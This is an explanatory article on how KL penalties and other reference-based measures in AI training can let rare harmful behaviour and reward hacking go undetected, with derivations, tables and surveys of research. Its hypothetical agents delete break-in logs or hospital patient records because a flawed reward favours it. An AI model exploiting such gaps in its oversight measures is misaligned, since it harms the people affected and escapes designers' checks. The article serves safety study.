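# How Reference Points in Alignment Methods Can Hide Dangerous Behaviour

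## Scoring behaviour by its distance from a reference

A kitchen scale's tare button sets the display to zero while a bowl is on the scale, so the display then shows only the weight of what the cook adds. If the bowl already held fifty grams of salt when the cook pressed the button, later readings leave out that salt, and a more precise scale would leave it out too.

Several methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, measure behaviour in much the same way. They do not rate an action as good or harmful. They measure how far it lies from a reference: a policy, a state of the world or a pattern of internal activity that the designer has set as the zero point. The result is a deviation score, and designers either charge the system for a high score during training or read it as a warning. In general form,

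$$D(x, r) = \sum_i w_i \, d\big(f_i(x), f_i(r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the system's behaviour and $r$ is the reference. The functions $f_i$ select what to compare, which may be the probabilities of actions, states of the world, or activations (the numbers a neural network computes at one of its layers). The function $d$ measures each difference, and the weights $w_i$, which may themselves depend on $x$, set how much each difference counts towards the total. The designer chooses $r$, $f_i$, $d$ and $w_i$, and each choice can lose information. For example, a kitchen scale measures only weight, so its reading stays the same if a cook swaps fifty grams of flour for fifty grams of sugar.

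KL penalties compare a model's action probabilities with those of an earlier model. Impact penalties compare the state of the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and some forms of activation steering use an average activation as the reference point. Of the three, KL penalties have the most developed mathematics, and the formula for their effect is short enough to work through by hand.

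### Policies, rewards and proxy rewards

KL penalties are used in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. A state is the situation the system faces, and a policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply these terms to language models. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the policy is the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one can just as well treat each token as an action.

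The true utility of a response is how well it does what the designers want, and no computer can evaluate that directly. Training therefore uses a substitute, which *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calls the proxy reward. The proxy reward may come from a rule, such as a check that the final answer to a maths problem matches the known one, or from a second language model acting as judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers train a network to give the preferred response the higher score. Where the proxy reward differs from the true utility, a policy can gain reward while serving its designers worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

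### The KL penalty and its optimum

The usual defence is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the same model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Fix a prompt, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy answers it with response $y$. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

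The KL divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the log ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. For example, a token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 has a log ratio of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. To estimate the divergence, developers sample responses from the model in training, compute each token's log-probability under both models, add up the differences for each response, and average the totals.

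KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, but it is not a true distance, because swapping the policies can change the result. The score weights each response by how likely the new policy is to produce it, so it rises when the new policy often does what the reference rarely did, and barely moves when the new policy stops doing something the reference did occasionally. Suppose the reference adds a safety warning to one response in a hundred and the new policy never does, with nothing else changed. The score is ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats. With the policies swapped, the divergence is infinite.

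Training then aims to maximise expected reward minus the penalty,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and β sets the price of a nat in units of reward. This objective has an exact solution, and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short proof. Write λ for the multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, every response must satisfy

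$$r(y) - \lambda = \beta\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

The log ratio therefore equals $r/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{Z}$$

with $Z$ rescaling the total to one. The objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is the only one. In words: take the reference policy, multiply each response's probability by exp(reward/β), and rescale.

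In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise calls KL regularisation a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimum.

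Two properties follow from the formula. If the reference gives a response probability zero, the optimal policy also gives it zero, because no finite factor lifts zero. (The penalty itself enforces this. As *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) notes, the divergence is finite only if the new policy also has zero wherever the reference does, and Fan's proof assumes as much.) Any response with a probability above zero, however small, can rise as far as its reward will carry it. Comparing two responses $a$ and $b$ makes this plain, since $Z$ cancels:

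$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If a response has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference and all the others earn equal reward, it needs a reward advantage of β times ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β, to reach a probability of one half. That is about 1.4 points of reward when β is 0.1, and 0.014 when β is 0.001. The required advantage grows only logarithmically with rarity, so a response a million times rarer would need just twice the advantage.

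The protection at exactly zero probability does little for language models, because they compute token probabilities with a function (the softmax) that never returns zero. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes KL-constrained training as redistributing probability within the pre-trained distribution. This restricts the model little, since that distribution gives practically any text some tiny probability.

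Real training only approximates the optimum. A one-in-a-million response may never be sampled, in which case its reward has no effect. The divergence estimate can also go wrong. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that a divergence estimator common in GRPO, a popular training algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, yields a biased gradient when developers put it directly into the loss. The formula is a guide to where training pushes, and a long enough run with a good enough search will get closer to the optimum it describes.

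### Hidden deviations

Let $H(x)$ be the harm a behaviour does, judged by what the designers actually want. A hidden deviation is a harmful change in behaviour for which

$$D(x, r) < \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad H(x) > h$$

where ε is the highest score the designers would let pass and $h$ is the least harm they would want to catch. Harm needs a zero point of its own. If the designers measured it from $r$ as well, whatever harm the reference already contains would drop out of both numbers, like the salt in the bowl. Nor can they make ε as small as they like, because useful training moves the policy too, and a threshold below the score of ordinary improvement would raise an alarm at every run.

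Many failures under a KL penalty are not hidden in this sense. Suppose the one-in-a-million response from earlier is harmful, and a flaw in the proxy reward gives it an advantage of 2 points. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy produces it 99.8 percent of the time. The KL divergence is then about 13.8 nats, which correctly reflects a large change from the reference. The policy still scores higher overall, because it gains 2.0 points of reward and loses only 1.4 to the penalty.

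Now compare a familiar action. An agent has the job of freeing disk space, and its reference policy deletes old log files half the time and archives them the other half. On one company's servers those logs are the only record of a break-in. Deletion frees more space, so the proxy reward again favours it by 2 points. A policy that always deletes lies only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference. The optimum formula gives these probabilities for the two harmful actions, each with the same 2-point advantage:

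| β | Action with reference probability one in a million | Action with reference probability one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 55% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 nearly eliminates the rare action. Because that action scored as a large change, a higher β, a cap on the total divergence or a corrected reward will each suppress it. The same increase barely reduces the deletions. The designers would need a β of about 10 to hold them at 55 percent, and at that setting a response with a 2-point advantage can improve its odds by at most 22 percent, however beneficial it is. A β high enough to stop a hidden deviation also stops harmless changes of the same size. The designers have to change the reference, what they compare with it or how they add up the differences, or else look for the harm in another way.

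It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. For *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge model that scored responses without reasoning first, then had a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, grade the results. The policies hacked the training judge in similar ways with no KL penalty and with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The hacks may have earned enough reward to outweigh the penalty even at 0.1, or they may have been close enough to the original policy that the penalty was small at every weight. Reward curves aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so researchers would need to measure the divergence on the hacked responses.

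### Why designers measure from a reference

Designers score behaviour by its distance from a reference mainly because harm is hard to specify. Liu and colleagues observe that safety, harmlessness and tone rarely reduce to one correct response that a model could imitate, and that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Using a reference takes even less work, because designers already have the earlier model, have usually tested it, and can compute the divergence without listing bad outcomes.

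There is also a statistical reason to keep a policy close to the initial one. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that the initial policy produced, so it is most reliable for similar responses. Ackermann and colleagues describe the KL penalty as the most common way to keep the policy where the proxy reward stays accurate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly justifies the penalty on the grounds that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, lists signs of such over-optimisation, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and maths reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. Most of these would be unusual for the initial policy, so measuring distance from it is a sensible way to catch them.

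The argument assumes that the reference is acceptable and that harmful behaviour tends to be far from it. Both are empirical claims about a particular model and task, and the derivation above is valid even when they are false.

### Which training recipes still use a KL penalty

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalise KL divergence from a reference policy. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes how developers have changed the way they set this penalty.

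The first team to apply RLHF to language models chose a target KL divergence from the reference model. A controller raised β, the weight on the KL penalty, when the policy's divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2 percent per step. Later recipes used a small fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning models now have no KL term.

The published recipes of 2025 and 2026 divide roughly by the kind of reward:

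- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty in its objective and varies its strength by domain. Its developers found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.
- *GLM-5* (2026) removes the term from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement".
- *Kimi K2.5* (2026) has no fixed reference. It penalises the squared log ratio to the policy that generated the latest responses, so the zero point moves along with training.
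- TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, sets β to zero. Lambert, one of its developers, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward.

Much of the case for dropping the penalty is that rules that check an answer are harder to exploit than reward models. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it when training with reward models or judges invites reward hacking. Developers may still measure the divergence after they stop penalising it. Lambert shows a training run of the open model OLMo-2-7B that logged the divergence with β set to zero. Lambert also notes that practitioners treat a very large value as a sign of a bug or a broken model, though a hidden deviation would pass that check.

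*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives KL divergence a larger role. Its developers first train specialist models with reinforcement learning, then merge more than ten of them by training a single model to minimise a weighted sum of its divergences from each. The specialists are the references, so the divergence from each one is zero when the model matches it exactly, including any fault that specialist picked up in its own training.

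## KL penalties and rare, extreme outcomes

Besides faults copied from the reference, a KL penalty can miss a fault that the reference hardly ever shows. Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's computers could delete the patient records, and its reference policy does so in one task out of a million. Training raises the rate to one in a thousand. With only two events to count, the deletion and everything else, the divergence is

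$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001} + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.0069 - 0.0010 = 0.0059 \text{ nats}$$

In another run, training changes only the agent's style. Half of its reports now open with "In summary", up from a tenth:

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.805 - 0.294 = 0.511 \text{ nats}$$

The harmless change incurs a KL penalty about 86 times as large. The deletion has the larger log ratio, 6.9 against 1.6, but each log ratio is weighted by the new policy's rate for that event, which is one in a thousand for the deletion and one in two for the phrase. The sum doesn't include the harm to the hospital, even though over a million tasks the new policy destroys the records about a thousand times instead of once.

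The reward does not have to be extreme to produce this change. By the optimum formula, an action's probability rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand if its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by 6.9β, or 0.69 points when β is 0.1.

For small probabilities, raising an event's probability from $q$ to $p$ adds roughly $p\,(\ln(p/q) - 1)$ nats of KL divergence. This amount shrinks almost in proportion to $p$, so a policy can make a very rare event more likely while adding very little divergence. If the rewards of rare events are large enough, doing so can greatly increase the policy's average reward.

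### How much reward a small divergence can buy

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this is possible. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. The answer depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how fast the probability of a very high reward falls as the reward rises. Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy earns more than $x$. The tail is heavy if

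$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{ax} \bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

so that $\bar F$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Otherwise the tail is light. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. Lognormal distributions and power laws have heavy ones, and so do financial returns.

Their Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution $Q$ of rewards, any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a distribution $P$ with a mean above $M$ and a KL divergence from $Q$ below $\varepsilon$. The average reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

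To prove it, set the reference mean to zero and choose a number $c$ and a threshold $t$ larger than $c$. Scale up all outcomes above $t$ by a common factor until their total probability is $c/t$, and scale down the rest to compensate. Each outcome above the threshold is worth more than $t$, so together they contribute at least $(c/t) \times t = c$ to the mean. Below the threshold the probabilities hardly change, and that part of the divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows. The part above the threshold is

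$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)} \;\le\; -\frac{c}{t} \ln \bar F(t)$$

Because the tail is heavy, $\bar F(t)$ eventually exceeds $e^{-at}$ for any positive $a$. The right-hand side is then less than $(c/t) \times at = ac$. Since $a$ can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero while the mean stays near or above $c$.

With $c = 10$, the construction raises the average from 2 to about 22 for a power-law reward with $\bar F(t) = 1/t^2$, and from 1 to about 11 for an exponential reward with $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$. These increases are the same whatever the threshold.

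| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding $t$ | KL divergence, power-law tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000017 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the exponential tail, the KL divergence needed to make an outcome likely grows about as fast as the outcome's value, so raising the threshold doesn't reduce the divergence needed for a given increase in the mean. Theorem 2 extends this to any light-tailed quantity. A limited divergence allows only a limited change in the mean, and that change approaches zero as the divergence does.

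These theorems concern distributions of rewards, whereas a language model chooses tokens. Theorem 3 covers the gap for any setting in which an action fully determines the next state and the reward depends only on the final state. Language models fit, because each token simply joins the end of the text and the reward model scores the finished response. The proof multiplies each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the divergence between the two distributions of texts equals the divergence between the two distributions of rewards. A policy can then reproduce the new distribution by giving each token the right conditional probability. (Strictly, a model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum. The argument still works approximately if the rewards follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values.)

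If the true utility has a light tail, Theorem 2 applies to it, and its average approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's, so the extra reward comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is too strong for this result, since a policy that is no better than its reference may still be safe. For a hidden deviation, the rare outcomes must also be harmful enough to matter even though they seldom happen, as deleting patient records is.

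*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a model in which the outcome is actually harmful. It builds on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which proved that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless or counterproductive. In the 2025 model, the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest where the true goal is lowest. The model represents optimisation by keeping only outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold $m$. As $m$ rises, the gap between the expected goal and its minimum shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $b$ describes the error's tail. With $b = 3$, raising the threshold tenfold shrinks the gap to about a hundredth of its size. The model has no KL penalty, so it shows how rare errors can do damage but not how often a penalised policy would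 produce them.

### When light tails are enough

Theorem 4 gives the hopeful case. If $V$ and $X$ both have light tails and are independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the average true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The reason is visible in the optimum formula, which multiplies each response's probability by

$$\exp(U/\beta) = \exp(V/\beta) \times \exp(X/\beta)$$

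If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the distribution of $V$ shifts exactly as it would if the reward contained no error. If both are also normal, the average of each rises by its own variance divided by β. Part of the policy's divergence only increases the error, but the policy still serves its designers better than the reference policy does.

Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models probably violate independence, and they show that weaker conditions are not always enough. Suppose $V$ is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of $V$, but selecting for ever-higher $U$ still brings the average of $V$ back to zero, because the highest scores come from mediocre responses with large errors.

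Correlation can do worse than that. For normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the expected goal grows with the threshold at a rate of

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the rate positive. If the variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the same expression gives −0.25, and pushing the proxy up pushes the goal down.

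Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Even if scores are normally distributed, wrong answers tend to get the top score once N is large enough, provided their scores vary more than those of right answers. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average, and the standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones. By Yano and colleagues' formula, wrong answers overtake right ones near $N = e^8$, or about 3,000 samples.

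However, such failures tend to require a large KL divergence. Choosing the best of 3,000 responses moves a policy up to 7 nats from its reference, over a thousand times the divergence in the patient-record example. By Theorem 2, a light-tailed quantity cannot move far when the divergence is near zero, and this applies to harm if harm is light-tailed. Light-tailed errors can still ruin a policy, but a designer who monitors the KL divergence is more likely to notice them.

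### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then measured rewards directly. They studied two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, in three ways:

- They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's rewards looked roughly normal. Starling's were harder to read: the upper tail was heavier than normal and included an outlier, and the Hill estimator, which estimates the weight of a tail from the largest values in a sample, came out near 0.20 for the higher values but fluctuated elsewhere.
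- They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens and scored them with Starling. These rewards again looked roughly normal, and the Hill estimate never settled at a value, as it should if the tail were heavy.
- They used an automated search, adapted from a method for finding jailbreaks, to look for token sequences that Starling rated highly.

The second test matters most, because the theorem concerns rewards under a plausible reference policy and nobody deploys a model that writes random tokens. The search found sequences that were extremely improbable under Llama and received only modest rewards. The highest-scoring sequence had a reward of 2.2377 and a log-probability near −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama.

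Kwa and colleagues give the gain in reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but that expression comes to 0.0190. The printed total is correct if the base reward was −0.3329 and its minus sign was left out. Either way, the gain is far smaller than the 1.3-point penalty the policy would incur at a β of 0.1. The researchers concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails, so they had not observed catastrophic Goodhart in these models.

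Later work mostly agrees. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines the scores that a newer reward model from the Skywork family gave to a small model's work on competition mathematics. In nine further samples, the top fifth of the scores fitted a normal curve well, even though the rest of the distribution was lopsided or had several peaks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. But they found a heavier upper tail when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses under a KL penalty. This evidence is indirect because the theorem depends on the tail under the reference policy, before any such training.

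*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the reward tail separately for each prompt, and its method becomes more cautious when the tail is heavy. But the paper rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Heavy tails in this sense are not evidence of the rare, enormous rewards that Theorem 1 requires.

These estimates are best treated as provisional. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested tail estimates on a toxicity classifier's scores. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the tail index, which measures how heavy the tail is, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The classifier's probabilities also appeared to have very heavy tails, with indices from about 0.9 to 1.2, but the indices fell to around zero or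 slightly below when Zhou converted the probabilities to an unbounded scale. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail model or check how stable its estimates were.

Sample size also limits the evidence. A sample of 30,000 responses has only a 3 percent chance of containing a one-in-a-million response, so claims about responses that rare usually have to be extrapolated from more common ones.

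### Whether training would find such a policy

Theorem 1 proves that a policy with high reward and low divergence exists. But Kwa and colleagues think ordinary KL-penalised training would more likely let both reward and divergence grow, in which case true utility might grow too. The policies with the lowest scores are also the hardest to find by trial and error. In the last row of the table, the reference policy exceeds the threshold once in $10^{14}$ attempts. A training run with a billion samples would almost certainly never produce such an outcome, and if it did, a reward in the tens of millions would be easy to spot in the logs.

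Training can still reach extreme outcomes gradually if the reward rises along the way. Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a proxy reward with two parts: a reward model's score, which stood for true utility, and a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" a little too often. Later, the model filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The KL penalty failed to contain the heavy-tailed error, but the run did not produce the nearly invisible policy of Theorem 1, since anyone reading the responses would have noticed the problem.

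The same researchers simulated best-of-N sampling with N up to 65,536. When the error was normal, true utility kept rising with N. When the error was lognormal or moderately heavy-tailed, true utility rose and then declined, usually starting to decline at an N of about a hundred or a thousand. With the heaviest-tailed error they tried, true utility never rose much above zero.

Theorem 1 does not apply when the reward is bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, which is about 0.054 at 0.0059 nats. Many current systems already have bounded rewards, such as a check that marks an answer right or wrong. But clipping rewards to a fixed range has a drawback when true outcomes have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if its reward treated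 that loss like a moderate one.

Bounding the reward also doesn't prevent the failure in the patient records example, which needs an advantage of only 0.69 points at a β of 0.1, well within a range from 0 to 1. The theorem needs heavy tails because it is about reaching an arbitrarily large average reward with almost no divergence. A designer worried about rare disasters has a problem under much weaker conditions, whenever a small probability of harm is unacceptable and the proxy reward slightly favours the harmful behaviour.

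The KL penalty can still help. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, a policy trained with the penalty performed much better than one trained without it. With a reward model built to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses, the policy did better without the penalty. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) work on image generators and penalise only the samples with the most uncertain rewards, about 10% of the total. Both methods try to correct the reward where it is least reliable.

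### Capping the probability ratio

Another remedy is to limit how much any action's probability may grow. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions of a reference distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is probably safe but a search for the most extreme apple might find only bad ones.

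Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the key property. If the reference takes action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, a quantilizer takes it with probability

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

If we multiply both sides by the cost of each action and sum over all actions, we find that the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the reference. This holds for any cost that is never negative, so the designers don't need to know which actions are costly.

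With a cap of 10, the probability of deleting patient records can rise from one in a million to at most one in a hundred thousand, which rules out the thousandfold increase from the opening example. The cap still allows the change of phrasing, which is a fivefold increase. Yet the change of phrasing has a larger KL divergence than the thousandfold increase in deletions. The quantilizer itself also has a large KL divergence. When it chooses from the top tenth of a large set of actions, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, about 390 times that of the policy that deletes the records a thousand times as often.

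KL divergence and a cap on ratios are two ends of one family, the Rényi divergences, which Zhang and colleagues propose as a replacement for KL. For an order α above 1,

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \sum_y \pi(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL divergence. As α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which is exactly what a quantilizer caps. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios:

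| Order | Deletion of records, one in a million to one in a thousand | Turn of phrase, 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL divergence) | 0.0059 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 3.45 | 1.27 |
| Infinite | 6.91 | 1.61 |

Order 2, which is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, still scores the phrase higher. At order 3 the deletion overtakes it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a class of heavy tails that fall off like $\exp(-x^\theta)$ for some positive θ. The class excludes power laws, and the bound does not shrink to zero with the divergence. A hard cap on ratios has neither limitation. If rewards are never negative, a cap of 10 keeps the average to at most ten times the reference's, whatever the tail, which is at most 20 in the power-law example.

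They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps their ranking but makes the tail heavier. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results. With the KL penalty, scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off. The researchers set β to 1 throughout. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty, which may explain some of the benefit.

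Caps also limit rare breakthroughs as much as rare catastrophes. Under a tenfold cap, a brilliant solution that the reference finds once in ten thousand attempts can become no more frequent than one in a thousand. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation for a similar reason, judging that they would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

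It also matters whether the cap applies to each token or to the whole sequence. If a policy may multiply each token's probability by 10, it can make a six-token sequence a million times more likely. MIRI similarly reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Finally, a cap limits only increases in probability. A quantilizer may stop doing something useful, such as adding a safety warning, if the proxy reward gives no credit for it. In Carey's analysis, the guarantee holds when the value that the proxy leaves out has an upper limit. If that value has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the reference has a guarantee.

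Carey tested quantilizers on versions of three standard simulated tasks (driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball), with human demonstrations as the reference. In all three, agents that maximised the proxy reward exploited it and did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and it needed a $q$ of 0.01, which allows any behaviour to become up to a hundred times as likely as in the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

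## KL penalties when the reference is an imitation of trusted behaviour

KL penalties and caps on probability ratios both depend on having a good reference. Ideally, the reference would be the policy of someone designers trust never to do certain things, such as a careful administrator who would never delete patient records. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from the administrator's would then never delete them either. But nobody can directly measure a person's action probabilities, so designers use a model that has learned to predict what such people do.

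*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this substitution removes much of the protection. In a situation unlike its training data, a careful predictor can't rule out actions that the person would never take, because nothing in the data excludes them. It has to give them some probability, and reinforcement learning can then raise that probability if the reward is high enough. The small initial probability reflects only the predictor's uncertainty, unlike in the earlier patient-record example, where the reference really did delete records once in a million tasks.

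### Close to the predictor, infinitely far from the person

Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1 illustrates the gap with coins. Suppose the trusted person's policy τ is a coin that never lands heads, where heads stands for some forbidden act. The predictor has limited data and gives heads a probability of 0.5 percent. The new policy π copies the predictor exactly. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.995} \approx 0.005, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \infty$$

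The last divergence is infinite because π sometimes lands heads and τ never does. The same construction works no matter how small the designers want the first two numbers to be.

Training keeps two divergences small. The predictor learns by minimising the divergence from the person to the predictor, which penalises it heavily for giving a low probability to something the person did, but very little for giving some probability to things the person never did. The KL penalty then limits the divergence from the new policy to the predictor. Neither step limits the divergence from the new policy to the person, which is the one designers care about.

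### The cost of switching to another behaviour

In the coin example, the forbidden act still happens only once in 200 tries. To see how cheaply a policy could make it routine, consider a Bayesian predictor. It holds a set of hypotheses $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$ about how the person behaves, each with a weight $w_i$, and it predicts with their weighted average. For a whole sequence of actions $y$,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = \sum_i w_i \, \nu_i(y) \;\ge\; w_j \, \nu_j(y)$$

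because no term in the sum is negative. Now let the new policy behave exactly as hypothesis $j$ describes. The ratio of its probability to the reference's is at most $1/w_j$ for every sequence, so

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\nu_j \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le -\ln w_j$$

This bound does not depend on the length of the sequence. A way of behaving with a weight of 1/1000 adds at most 6.9 nats of KL divergence in total, whether the policy continues it for ten actions or ten million.

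The KL penalty levels off because the predictor updates the weights on its hypotheses as the behaviour continues. Suppose its main hypothesis, with a weight of 0.999, is that a teacher fails to answer one message in ten, and its other hypothesis, with a weight of 0.001, is that the teacher never answers. The predictor then assigns a run of $n$ silences a probability of $0.999 \times 0.1^n + 0.001$.

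| Silences in a row | Total cost with both hypotheses | Total cost with the main hypothesis alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 nats | 2.3 nats |
| 3 | 6.2 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 5 | 6.9 nats | 11.5 nats |
| 100 | 6.9 nats | 230 nats |

After five silences, the weight of the second hypothesis has risen to 99 percent, and further silences are almost free.

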